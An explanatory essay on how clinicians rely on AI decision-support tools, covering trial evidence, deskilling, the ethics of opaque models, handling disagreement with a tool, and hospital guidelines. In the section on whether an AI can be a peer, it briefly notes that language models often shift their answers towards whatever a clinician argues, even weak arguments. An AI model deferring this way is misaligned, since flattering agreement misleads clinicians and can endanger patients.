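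In the 2026 trial, officers received no additional incentives to follow the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and did not follow 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Alert fatigue may explain some of the failures to follow alerts, though an officer might also ignore good advice because the patient has already left or can't afford the test. Patients could not benefit from advice that officers did not follow, which may partly explain why the trial found no clear effect on treatment failure.

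### Do clinicians lose their skills?

*Deskilling* means that clinicians become less able to work unaided after using a tool. It matters most when they have to manage without the tool because it is unavailable or wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight possible ones on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one.

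*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The doctors were experienced, so the fall was not due to trainees who had never learned to work without AI.

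A fall of six percentage points is large, but the study was observational and can't show that AI caused it. All the centres introduced AI at about the same time, so there was no group of doctors without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway. The patients may have differed between the two periods, although the study adjusted for some of their characteristics. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in total after introducing AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, but it may be long enough to get used to waiting for the software to highlight something, which would be easier to reverse.

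The Kenyan clinics provide some evidence in the other direction. Korom and colleagues looked at the first alert in each part of a visit, before the officer had received any advice on that part. The share of visits with a red alert at this stage fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among the others. The researchers concluded that officers were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes, which is plausible, but officers may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last without the tool.

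The difference may come from how the tools work. AI Consult gives feedback after the officer has made a decision, while the colonoscopy software marks growths as the doctor is looking for them. This explanation fits both results, but no study has compared the two designs directly.

### What one-off experiments miss

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect alert fatigue, learning or deskilling, because these take time to develop. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 of the trials dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

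They separate four effects, which are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose these are the shares of colonoscopies in which doctors find an adenoma:

| Doctor's experience with the tool | Without the tool today | With the tool today |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used it | 28% | 34% |
| Has used it for months | 24% | 31% |

The *immediate effect* is the change in a doctor's results when they first use the tool, here a gain of 6 points (34 − 28). The *habituation effect* is how results with the tool change as the doctor gets used to it, here a loss of 3 points (31 − 34). Their sum is the *global effect*, a gain of 3 points (31 − 28), which is what a hospital can expect if it adopts the tool permanently. The *skilling effect* is how prior use of the tool changes the doctor's results without it, here a loss of 4 points (24 − 28). It would be positive if the doctor had learned from using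 the tool.

A one-off experiment measures the immediate effect, so it would make this tool look twice as good as it is. A study in which the same doctors worked with and without the tool for months could be even more misleading. It would show a gain of up to 7 points (31 − 24), partly because using the tool had made the doctors worse at working without it.

Working with AI could have changed how radiologists in the MASAI trial read mammograms without it. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for. The trial overstated the benefit of AI if working with it made them less careful in sessions without it, and understated the benefit if they learned from it. The published results can't show which, if either, happened.

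The Kenyan trial avoided this problem by assigning each officer to one group throughout. But Penda had introduced an early version of AI Consult in February 2024, and had given half its clinicians the newer version in January 2025, three months before the trial began. So many officers in the group without the tool had probably used it before. If they had learned from it and remembered what they learned, the trial would have underestimated how much the tool helps officers who have never had it.

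Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can measure all four effects. It randomly assigns clinicians to always have the tool, never have it, get it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. A hospital that introduces a tool one department at a time could adopt much of this design by choosing the order at random. It would also have to switch the tool off for some clinicians, which becomes harder to justify once staff believe the tool protects patients.

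## What justifies relying on a tool whose reasoning cannot be inspected?

A clinician can have good reason to believe an opaque tool's output without knowing how the tool produced it, if someone has shown that the tool is accurate for similar patients. Philosophers disagree about what else the clinician needs before acting on the output.

Patients and colleagues expect a doctor to have reasons for a decision. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia, a colleague can ask why, look at the part of the X-ray she points to, and disagree. An *opaque model*, or black box, gives a conclusion without reasons that anyone can check this way. It may use millions of numerical settings learned from past cases, and even its designers can't trace how those settings led to a particular answer.

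*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) contrasts two positions. On the *Explanation View*, clinicians are justified in using an opaque tool's output only if they can get an explanation of why the tool produced it. On the *Validation View*, it is enough that the tool has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. One could also reject both views and hold that clinicians need something in addition to validation, but that this is not an explanation of each output.

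### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London, whom Holm cites for the Validation View, argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on black boxes. Explanations matter most in fields where experts know nearly all the relevant causes, such as structural engineering, but this is rarely true of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They justified using both drugs by evidence that they helped patients.

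Theories can also mislead doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed as much tissue as they could, believing this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most were based on a plausible theory. London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing is better evidence than an explanation. Choosing a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand would then harm patients.

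The argument shows that doctors don't always need an explanation, but it supports a particular AI tool only if someone has tested that tool as thoroughly as a drug, and often nobody has. Babic, Gerke and colleagues pointed out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that the FDA had cleared most AI devices because they resembled products already on sale, usually without requiring a clinical trial. Software also changes in ways that aspirin doesn't, such as when the developer releases a new version or the hospital changes how it records the data the tool depends on.

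### What can show that an algorithm is reliable

London's position fits well with *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain that process. Most people cannot say how they recognise their friends' faces, but a reliabilist would still count their beliefs about who is in front of them as justified.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to medical AI and call the result *computational reliabilism*. They argue, for example, that medical staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. Put more formally, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system whose first results were right by luck. This is surely true, but it is a weak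 standard because it doesn't say how often a dose may be wrong.

A single dose can't show whether the program is reliable or lucky, so staff need other evidence. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds, which Durán and Formanek had originally proposed for computer simulations:

- *Verification and validation:* developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis:* they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how they built it.
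- *Track record:* they look at past successes and failures in designing and running such programs.
- *Expert knowledge:* specialists judge the program and its results.

Durán and Jongsma are most interested in expert knowledge because medicine depends on it so heavily. They also say the list needs adjusting for medical AI.

A tool's tested reliability limits what a doctor can justifiably believe from its output. When the sepsis alarm flags a patient, it is right 14% of the time. Even thorough testing of the alarm therefore justifies a doctor in believing that a flagged patient might have sepsis, but not that the patient does.

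Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations would give clinicians better grounds for belief. Developers often explain an opaque algorithm by using a second algorithm, which clinicians then have to trust as well. If the second one is also opaque, clinicians are still relying on reasoning they can't inspect. Durán and Jongsma also call transparency necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability, which is somewhat at odds with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that several commentators questioned whether reliability could replace transparency.

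Durán and Jongsma distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both can believe the prediction, and its accuracy doesn't determine which of them is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, remain more worried about opaque tools than Durán and Jongsma are, but credit them with recognising this limit.

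### Patients unlike those in the test

A tool's reliability can differ between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A reliabilist can address this by asking each hospital to test the tool on its own patients.

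Rare groups are harder to deal with because a tool can often be wrong about them with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose a developer tests a tool on 10,000 patients and it is right about 9,500 of them, or 95%. The 10,000 include 100 transplant recipients, whose drugs can hide the usual signs of infection, and the tool is right about only 60 of them. It is right about 9,440 of the other 9,900 patients, which is also roughly 95%.

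Developers could reveal the problem by reporting accuracy for each group, but results from small groups are uncertain. If the test included only 30 transplant recipients and the tool made no mistakes on them, its true error rate for these patients could still be about 10%, twice the rate for patients overall.

An individual patient also belongs to many groups. Suppose the tool is right 96% of the time for women, 93% for people over 70 and 60% for transplant recipients. Which figure applies to a 75-year-old woman with a transplanted kidney, if nobody like her was in the test? Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Any way of forming a belief can be described in many ways, some more reliable than others, and reliabilism alone provides no rule for choosing among them. The 60% is probably the safest guide, but only because we have a medical reason to think the transplant matters more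 than her age or sex.

Doctors face a similar problem with drugs, as London notes, because their patients often differ from those in the trials. But doctors usually know something about how a drug acts in the body, so they can work out, for example, that a drug cleared by the kidneys may build up in a patient with kidney disease. With an opaque model, they have much less basis for judging which differences matter.

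London proposes limiting each tool to the tasks for which researchers have tested it, much as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions. Developers would look for circumstances in which the tool becomes inaccurate, and hospitals would keep checking its accuracy after adopting it. These measures would exclude many patients for whom the tool is unsuitable, but not those who are unusual in a way that nobody has thought to test.

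### The case for requiring explanations

An explanation can reveal an error that testing misses. Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept more of them alive. Using these predictions to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change the weight given to asthma.

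London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under the usual care, and that the mistake would lie in using it to answer a different question. That seems right, but accuracy tests on past records would not have exposed the mistake, because the patients with asthma really had survived more often. A trial of the network in use might have exposed the danger, but only after putting patients at risk, so inspecting the model first was safer.

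This is a good argument for letting researchers inspect a model before a hospital uses it, but a weaker one for giving doctors an explanation with every result. *Critical Engagement* (2025) comes closer to defending such explanations, arguing that clinicians who understand how a model reaches its recommendations can compare them with their own reasoning, reconsider their judgments and improve their practice. In experiments, however, explanations have often failed to help clinicians notice mistakes. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, reports a study of skin-lesion diagnosis in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

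Holm's own case for explanations rests on respect for patients. In *shared decision-making*, the doctor and patient discuss the evidence and choose a treatment that suits the patient's values. Holm uses an example from Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, in which an opaque AI ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the AI is very accurate, but not why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks this is too little information for a shared decision, although he accepts that validation may be enough for some other medical decisions.

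Durán and Jongsma would answer that a tool offering only one treatment restricts the patient's choice whether or not it is opaque. A tool could instead rank several treatments and give the risks of each, and the doctor would then need to explain the treatments rather than the algorithm. In the doctoral thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra also argues that shared decisions do not require explanations of a model's reasoning.

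This reply is mostly convincing. The woman needs to know her chances with each operation, how uncertain they are, and what life would be like afterwards. She also needs to know whether the AI ranked the treatments by how long patients lived or by something else, because she may care more about avoiding major surgery than about a small gain in survival. The AI's designers can tell her doctor what it ranks by, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

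Explanations matter more when someone wants to contest a decision. Babic and colleagues, who oppose a general requirement to explain medical AI, make an exception for tools that allocate scarce resources. If software decides who gets a limited number of dialysis machines, a patient who is refused one has a claim to know the rules. For these tools, Babic and colleagues would use a model that people can understand from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

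### Explanations made after the fact

Babic and colleagues distinguish *interpretable* AI from *explainable* AI. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow, such as a score that adds points for age and blood pressure. Explainable AI pairs a black-box model with a second, simpler model to account for its outputs. Developers fit the simpler model to the black box's predictions rather than to patients' outcomes. The simpler model can't match the black box perfectly, or clinicians could use it instead.

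The explanation may therefore not describe what the black box did. Suppose a black box flags patients for sepsis, and a simple rule about age and blood pressure gives the same answer as the black box for 95 patients in 100. The rule is wrong about the black box for the other five. Even for the 95, the black box may be responding to something else, such as blood tests taken at night, which doctors tend to order for patients who worry them. If the hospital started testing everyone at night, the black box could fail, and clinicians could not have foreseen this from the explanation. Babic and colleagues call what clinicians gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding". They add that a tiny change to an image can produce a very different explanation.

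*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives the main reply, which is that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments, yet we rely on them anyway. But a colleague's explanation can mislead us too, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI's explanations are good enough.

Another reply is that a simplified account can be false and still explain something. Holm gives the example of the ideal gas law, which leaves out many details of real gases but still helps people understand them. Physicists have tested the law, though, and know roughly when it fails. Holm accepts that AI explanations don't yet meet this standard, but thinks it is too early to assume that developers can't get them there.

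A fair test of an explanation is whether it helps users predict what the black box will do when the inputs change. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped users do this, and another by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods gave reassuring results even for untrained models. In a later paper, Babic and Cohen call after-the-fact explanations "insincere", according to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. Hatherley and colleagues illustrate the problem with a manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens his own role but blames the budget. The budget may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but his excuse is useless for predicting what he will do if more money arrives.

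Explanations therefore need testing just as the tools do. Babic and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds. A doctor who suspected that the sepsis tool gave blood pressure no weight could enter a different reading and see whether the score changed. This shows how the tool itself behaves, though only for the changes the doctor thinks to try.

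### Instrument, testimony or expert opinion?

How a clinician should check an AI's output depends partly on what kind of evidence the output is. Durán and Jongsma compare opaque AI with an MRI scanner, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding it. If an AI is like an instrument, the hospital should test it on known cases, monitor it, and learn when it fails. This approach suits risk scores and image analysis fairly well, but AI errors can be harder to correct for. A thermometer that reads half a degree too high usually does so for everyone, so a nurse can adjust for it, whereas an AI's errors may be concentrated in a group nobody has identified. Running the AI again may not help either, because a typical risk model gives the same answer for the same data.

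Believing someone's testimony means relying on their honesty as well as their knowledge. Holm points out that an AI has no motives of its own, so a doctor can rely on it but can't trust it the way they trust a colleague. The idea of testimony better fits what people say when they vouch for the tool. Babic and colleagues note that many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but have good reason to use it because the FDA approved it and other experts examine and prescribe it. To check such testimony about an AI tool, a hospital should ask who tested the tool and what they stood to gain. Epic, for example, reported much better accuracy for its sepsis model than outside researchers found.

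An LLM that answers in full sentences can seem more like an expert. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses what makes a source an *epistemic authority*, meaning that it is better placed than the person relying on it to reach the truth about a subject. Some philosophers say an authority must have beliefs and be able to give its reasons, which would probably exclude an opaque model. Others say it only has to be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. By that standard, an AI could be an authority for a junior doctor but not for a specialist, or on X-rays but not on what a patient wants.

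The stakes are high because, under the *pre-emption thesis* described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), an authority's view should replace your own weighing of the evidence instead of being added to it. Many people already treat calculators this way. Bjerring and Busch argue that if AI becomes more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with it. But a doctor who simply adopted the AI's view would ignore any information they had about the patient that the AI lacked.

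Doctors usually check an expert's opinion by asking for reasons. An LLM can also give reasons, which may be useful even if they don't describe how it reached its answer. When a model advised against adenosine for the young woman with asthma and a racing heart, it cited a guideline. Her doctor could read the guideline and check whether it applied to her. If it did, it was a good reason to avoid the drug, whether or not it had influenced the model, and the doctor would be relying on the guideline instead of the model. A risk score gives the doctor nothing comparable to look up.

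### Who has to understand the tool?

Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, ask what doctors must be able to do for patients to share in decisions. Doctors have to understand the patient's condition and options, have evidence they can trust, weigh the benefits and risks, and explain all this to the patient. Gundersen and Bærøe then compare four models of who should make sure that AI supports these duties:

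| Model | Who must understand the tool | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | Clinicians, who must know how to use its output but not how designers built it | Clinicians can't control the design or fully account for the output |
| Ethical design | Designers, who build values such as fairness and privacy into it | Designers settle questions that depend on the patient |
| Collaborative | Clinicians and designers together, with help from ethicists | It can't settle whether society should accept a technology that transforms care |
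| Public deliberation | Policymakers and the public as well | It is unclear how to organise the debate |

The threshold for a sepsis alarm shows how the models differ. Under the ordinary evidence model, the company can set the threshold without consulting doctors, who then judge each alarm for themselves. Under the ethical design model, designers try to build in the right balance between missed cases and false alarms. But if the designers favour early detection too strongly, doctors may have no way to reduce the excess false alarms. Under the collaborative model, doctors help to choose the threshold, designers explain what the score means and when it is unreliable, and both review the results after the hospital adopts the tool.

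Gundersen and Bærøe favour the collaborative model for most medical AI. It would probably have helped with the pneumonia network, because doctors would have known that patients with asthma went straight to intensive care. But collaboration can't make an opaque model transparent, since its designers can't follow its reasoning either. They can tell doctors what data they used, what the model predicts, and where it tends to fail. Much of this is the evidence that reliabilists ask for, and a company could also provide it under the ordinary evidence model. Most doctors who use a tool won't have helped design it, so they will still have to trust what its designers tell them.

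Gundersen and Bærøe reserve public deliberation for AI that would fundamentally change the relationship between doctors and patients. A sepsis alarm probably doesn't need it, but a system that replaced most conversations with doctors might, because doctors learn compassion and a sense of injustice partly from meeting people who are ill. Accuracy tests would not measure the loss of that learning, and neither doctors nor designers have any special authority to decide whether better diagnoses are worth it.

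## What should a clinician do when the tool disagrees?

When a clinician disagrees with a tool's output, she should check whether she has relevant information that the tool didn't use. If she does, she often has good reason to act on her own judgment. If she doesn't, the disagreement is a reason to doubt her judgment and look for more evidence. Some disagreements are about which outcome matters most, and only the patient can settle those.

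### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Suppose two equally good radiologists read the same scan, and one sees a tumour where the other sees nothing. *Conciliationists* think both should become less confident when they learn of the disagreement. Some hold the stricter *equal weight view*, that each should give her colleague's opinion as much weight as her own. Defenders of *steadfast* views think a radiologist may keep her original judgment.

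Conciliationists argue that one of the radiologists has made a mistake, and that neither had any reason beforehand to think the other was more likely to be wrong. Defenders of steadfast views reply that the scan has not changed. If it does show a tumour, the radiologist who saw it has good evidence, and shouldn't discard it because a colleague misread the same scan. But the radiologist who misread it may feel just as sure.

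Grote and Berens (2020) applied this debate to medical AI. In their example, a clinician is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, and an algorithm is about as confident that it is another. If no third disease is possible, giving both opinions equal weight leaves the clinician at 50% for each. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* gives a formula for this, which adds the two sets of probabilities and rescales them to total 100%.

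Grote and Berens say the equal weight view makes deferring to the algorithm the most reasonable choice, but a clinician who is 50% confident has no more reason to accept the algorithm's answer than her own. She has a reason to do another test. Their warning that the two 80% figures may not mean the same thing is more convincing. Many algorithms are overconfident, and people's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to how often they are right.

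Some doctors seem to compromise between their own judgment and the tool's advice. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners (GPs) descriptions of hypothetical patients and advice from a validated cancer risk calculator. On average, the GPs weighed their own judgment and the calculator's equally, giving the calculator far more weight than the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI. But this average could hide a mix of GPs who ignored the calculator and GPs who copied it.

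### Can an AI be a peer?

An AI rarely has the same evidence as the clinician. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts a colleague who has examined the patient, and can say why she disagrees, with a statistical function trained on data from past patients. Doctors tend to ask a colleague when they are already in doubt, but an algorithm gives its output on every case, so it will contradict them in many cases where they felt sure.

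Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that an AI cannot be a peer because doctors settle disagreements by exchanging reasons. A doctor can mention a finding to her colleague, who may change his mind or explain why the finding doesn't matter, but an algorithm responds only to data. Methods for interpreting its output don't solve the problem, they argue, because the doctor has to bring her own assumptions to the interpretation. So she must justify rejecting the AI's diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it.

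Some compare the AI to a colleague who gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before he can defend it. Even if he had an excellent record, they say, the doctor he disagreed with could not simply adopt his diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. That seems right, but his record still gives her a reason to be less confident in her own diagnosis, because advice can be good evidence even if the adviser is not a peer.

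Kempt and Nagel wrote before doctors could discuss a case with an LLM. A doctor can now tell a model about a finding it lacked and ask whether its answer changes. But models often shift their answers towards whatever a clinician tells them, so a model may change its answer even when the clinician's argument is weak.

In practice, clinicians may not think of these tools as colleagues. The obstetricians and midwives interviewed for *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* wanted AI to be reliable but did not see it as an authority they should adjust their beliefs to.

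### The pressure to defer

Grote and Berens worry that a clinician may defer to the algorithm for reasons that have little to do with who is right. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to its record of accuracy, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she seems to have ignored evidence. Deferring is therefore safer for her even when her own judgment would be better for the patient. This resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors choose care partly to protect themselves from blame. A clinician who is short of time may also start interpreting the evidence to fit the algorithm's answer.

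A colleague's support can reduce this pressure. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians' understanding of risk and uncertainty*, GPs said that discussing a decision with a colleague reassured them, and some also saw it as protection if a patient later complained. One described going to "a sensible colleague" to confirm that neither of them would act on the risk information. But a doctor who mainly wants support can choose a colleague who is likely to agree.

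### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a *rule of disagreement*, under which a physician makes a diagnosis before consulting the AI. If the AI agrees, she can go ahead. If it contradicts her, she has to get a second opinion from another physician. She makes her diagnosis first because, as they warn in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a physician who had already seen the AI's diagnosis could work backwards to make her own fit. Under this rule, humans remain responsible for every diagnosis, and the AI doesn't need to give reasons.

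Kempt and Nagel accept that this gives up some of the benefits of AI. A physician still has to diagnose every patient, so the AI's speed saves little time and hospitals short of specialists get little relief. They would make an exception for places without doctors if laypeople could use the tool safely enough, because the need for some care would outweigh the risk of misdiagnosis.

In the earlier example of 100 patients, the rule would require a second physician for the 26 cases of disagreement. That would save work in a screening programme where two radiologists read every mammogram, but add work on a ward where one doctor normally decides. If the second physician was right 80% of the time, whether or not the first was right, about 93 decisions would be correct, compared with 90 for the AI alone. Two doctors with similar training probably make some of the same errors, so the real benefit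 would be smaller.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of justification should be the same whether or not the AI agrees, since both the physician and the AI may be wrong. Agreement can give false reassurance. But if the two err independently, as in the example, the physician is wrong far more often when the AI disagrees, so it makes sense to check disagreements first.

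### Different kinds of disagreement

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) criticises three common approaches: deferring to the AI, overruling it, and asking another physician.

They think supporters of deference are too quick to treat a tool as an expert because it is accurate. They argue that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that accuracy figures leave out what patients say about their illness and what experienced doctors notice but can't easily put into words. They count Grote and Berens among the supporters, which is a little unfair, because Grote and Berens also say that doctors cannot yet assess an algorithm well enough to justify deferring to it.

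Many guidelines require that people be able to overrule an AI, but don't specify when they should. Pozzi and colleagues worry that clinicians will reject good advice just because they dislike algorithms. Documented medical cases are lacking, so they use the example of a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a roller coaster's computerised safety system.

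Asking another physician takes time, which a patient with a dangerous clot may not have. The second physician may also propose a third treatment. Even if the two physicians agree, they still haven't resolved the disagreement with the AI.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that how a clinician should respond to a disagreement depends on its source and on what the tool is for. A tool that detects diabetic eye disease from an image may be able to make the diagnosis alone, but most tools supply one piece of evidence among several. In their main example, a 75-year-old has a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A hypothetical tool recommends full-dose blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without drugs.

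The physician and the tool may disagree because the physician has seen that the patient is stable and the tool lacks that information. They may have the same information but weigh the earlier bleeding differently. Or each recommendation may guard against a different risk, the tool's against the clot and the physician's against another bleed. After reconsidering, the physician might choose a short course of blood thinners, which partly follows the tool's advice.

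Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure can cover all disagreements between clinicians and tools. They are probably right, but their conclusion helps a busy physician little more than the guidelines they criticise. A compromise between the two recommendations isn't always safe, since a weaker treatment may carry much of the risk and provide little of the benefit.

### One patient under each rule

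Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain and mild breathlessness. From his vital signs, blood results and medical record, a tool estimates a 1% chance of a clot in his lungs and recommends discharge. The physician has examined him and estimates 15%, because one calf is swollen and the breathlessness came on suddenly, neither of which is in the record. A CT scan would probably settle the question, but it would expose him to some radiation and require an injection of dye.

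| Rule | What the physician does | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the tool | Sends him home | Ignores the swollen calf |
| Keep her own judgment | Orders the scan | Would allow the same response to a groundless suspicion |
| Give both equal weight | Lowers her estimate to 8% and probably still orders the scan | Treats the tool as if it had examined him |
| Ask another physician | Waits for a colleague to examine him | The scan might be quicker |
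| Find the source of the disagreement | Gives the tool the missing facts or orders the scan | Relies on her to identify the source correctly |

Giving the clinician and the tool equal weight probably still leads to a scan, because missing a clot could do far more harm than an unnecessary scan. Pozzi and colleagues put the death rate from untreated clots in the lung at up to 30%. With the man's chance of a clot at 8%, sending him home could carry a risk of death of up to 2.4%.

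The physician's examination justifies departing from the tool's advice. In *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue that doctors have professional freedom only because it serves patients. On this view, doctors may not ignore a tool that improves care, but they have a right, and sometimes a duty, to reject its advice when they have reason to think something else is better for the patient in front of them. The swollen calf is such a reason. If the physician had found nothing unusual and suspected a clot mainly because she had missed one the week before, she should move her estimate most of the way towards the tool's 1%.

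A doctor's hunch is harder to assess. Pozzi and colleagues think deferring to the tool undervalues an experienced doctor's gut feeling, while Bjerring and Busch treat such know-how as a possible excuse for departing from a superior AI's advice. A hunch is good evidence if the doctor's past hunches were usually right, but she may never have tracked how often they were.

If the tool accepts new information, the physician can enter the swelling and the sudden onset. If its estimate then rises to 12%, most of the disagreement came from missing evidence. If the estimate stays at 1%, she should ask whether the tool uses these signs at all, or whether the developers tested it on patients who have them. If a scanner is available, she should probably order the scan anyway. She should often order one too when the tool suspects a clot and she does not, although scanning after every disagreement would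 expose many healthy people to radiation.

Funer and Wiesing say that doctors can use this freedom only if they have enough information about the tool, the skill to fit its output into a decision, and permission to depart from it. Doctors may need to be taught the skill. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports a proposal to train physicians specifically in handling disagreements with AI.

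### When the disagreement is about values

A clinician and a tool can agree on every fact and still recommend different treatments. Suppose patients live an average of 30 months with treatment A, including 12 months with severe side effects, and 24 months with treatment B, including 2 months with severe side effects. A tool that ranks treatments by length of life puts A first, while one that ranks them by months free of severe side effects puts B first, by 22 to 18.

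A patient may also think a month with severe side effects is worth some fraction *w* of a good month. A is then worth 18 + 12*w* good months and B is worth 22 + 2*w*, so A is better for anyone whose *w* is above 0.4. More accurate forecasts would improve the estimates of months, but *w* depends on the patient's preference, and a second physician would only add another person's.

*Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) argues that if a tool's value judgments are fixed and hidden, medicine could return to paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's old role of deciding what is best for the patient. McDougall's example is Watson for Oncology, the IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. According to her description, quoted in *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020), Watson sorted treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by disease-free survival.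 Doctors could also look up side effects. She wants tools to be *value-flexible*, so that they respond to each patient's goals.

Di Nucci and colleagues defend the view that Watson only gave advice and that the doctor and patient still made the decision. But they recognise that doctors could give Watson anything from very little influence to full control. The distinction between advising and deciding is weaker in practice, since radiologists who saw an LLM's ranked list of diagnoses usually followed its first choice even when it was wrong.

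Gerdes (2025), in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, defends ranked lists because too many options can also stop patients from making an informed choice. A patient who receives five treatments in no particular order may try to compare all ten pairs, while a ranking gives them somewhere to start. Gerdes suggests that the ranking can reflect what a rational person would consider in their best interest, but two rational patients with different values of *w* would rank A and B differently. Gerdes makes a good argument for ranking the options, but the ranking should follow the patient's priorities.

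In shared decision-making, the clinician has to know how the tool ranks treatments and ask what the patient cares about before showing the list. If the tool can't take the patient's answer into account, she should set the ranking aside and discuss the expected results of each treatment. She should also be careful not to quietly replace the tool's ranking with her own preference.

Even the advice to discharge the man with chest pain contains a value judgment. If the tool's estimate of 1% is right, his risk of dying after going home could be up to 3 in 1,000, and somebody decided that was low enough to skip the scan. The man might disagree, or he might accept a higher risk because he has a child waiting at home.

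The patient is poorly placed to judge whether the tool or the physician is right about the clot. *The Deception of Certainty* relates conflicts between doctors and algorithms to the *novice/two-expert problem*, in which someone without expertise has to decide which of two experts to believe. The physician shouldn't leave him with that problem. She can tell him that the software rated his risk as low, that the rating didn't take his calf into account, and that she thinks the chance of a clot is closer to 15%. He can then decide whether to have the scan.

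## What do professional and hospital guidelines ask for?

Professional bodies want hospitals to test an AI tool on their own patients, train the people who will use it, and keep checking it afterwards. They say much less about what a clinician should do when she disagrees with the tool. Most of their advice is voluntary.

The most detailed American guidance for hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits healthcare organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. They published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. In May 2026, the Coalition for Health AI (2026) added eight playbooks with specific steps for following this advice.

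Hospitals do not have to follow these guidelines. The Joint Commission launched a certification for responsible use of AI in June 2026, but it is voluntary and does not validate individual tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hospitals would find its requirements much harder to ignore if they were a condition of accreditation. The law firm Baker Donelson suggests in *AI Governance in Health Care* that certification may already be useful as evidence in a lawsuit, and that hospitals without a comparable programme may face more scrutiny.

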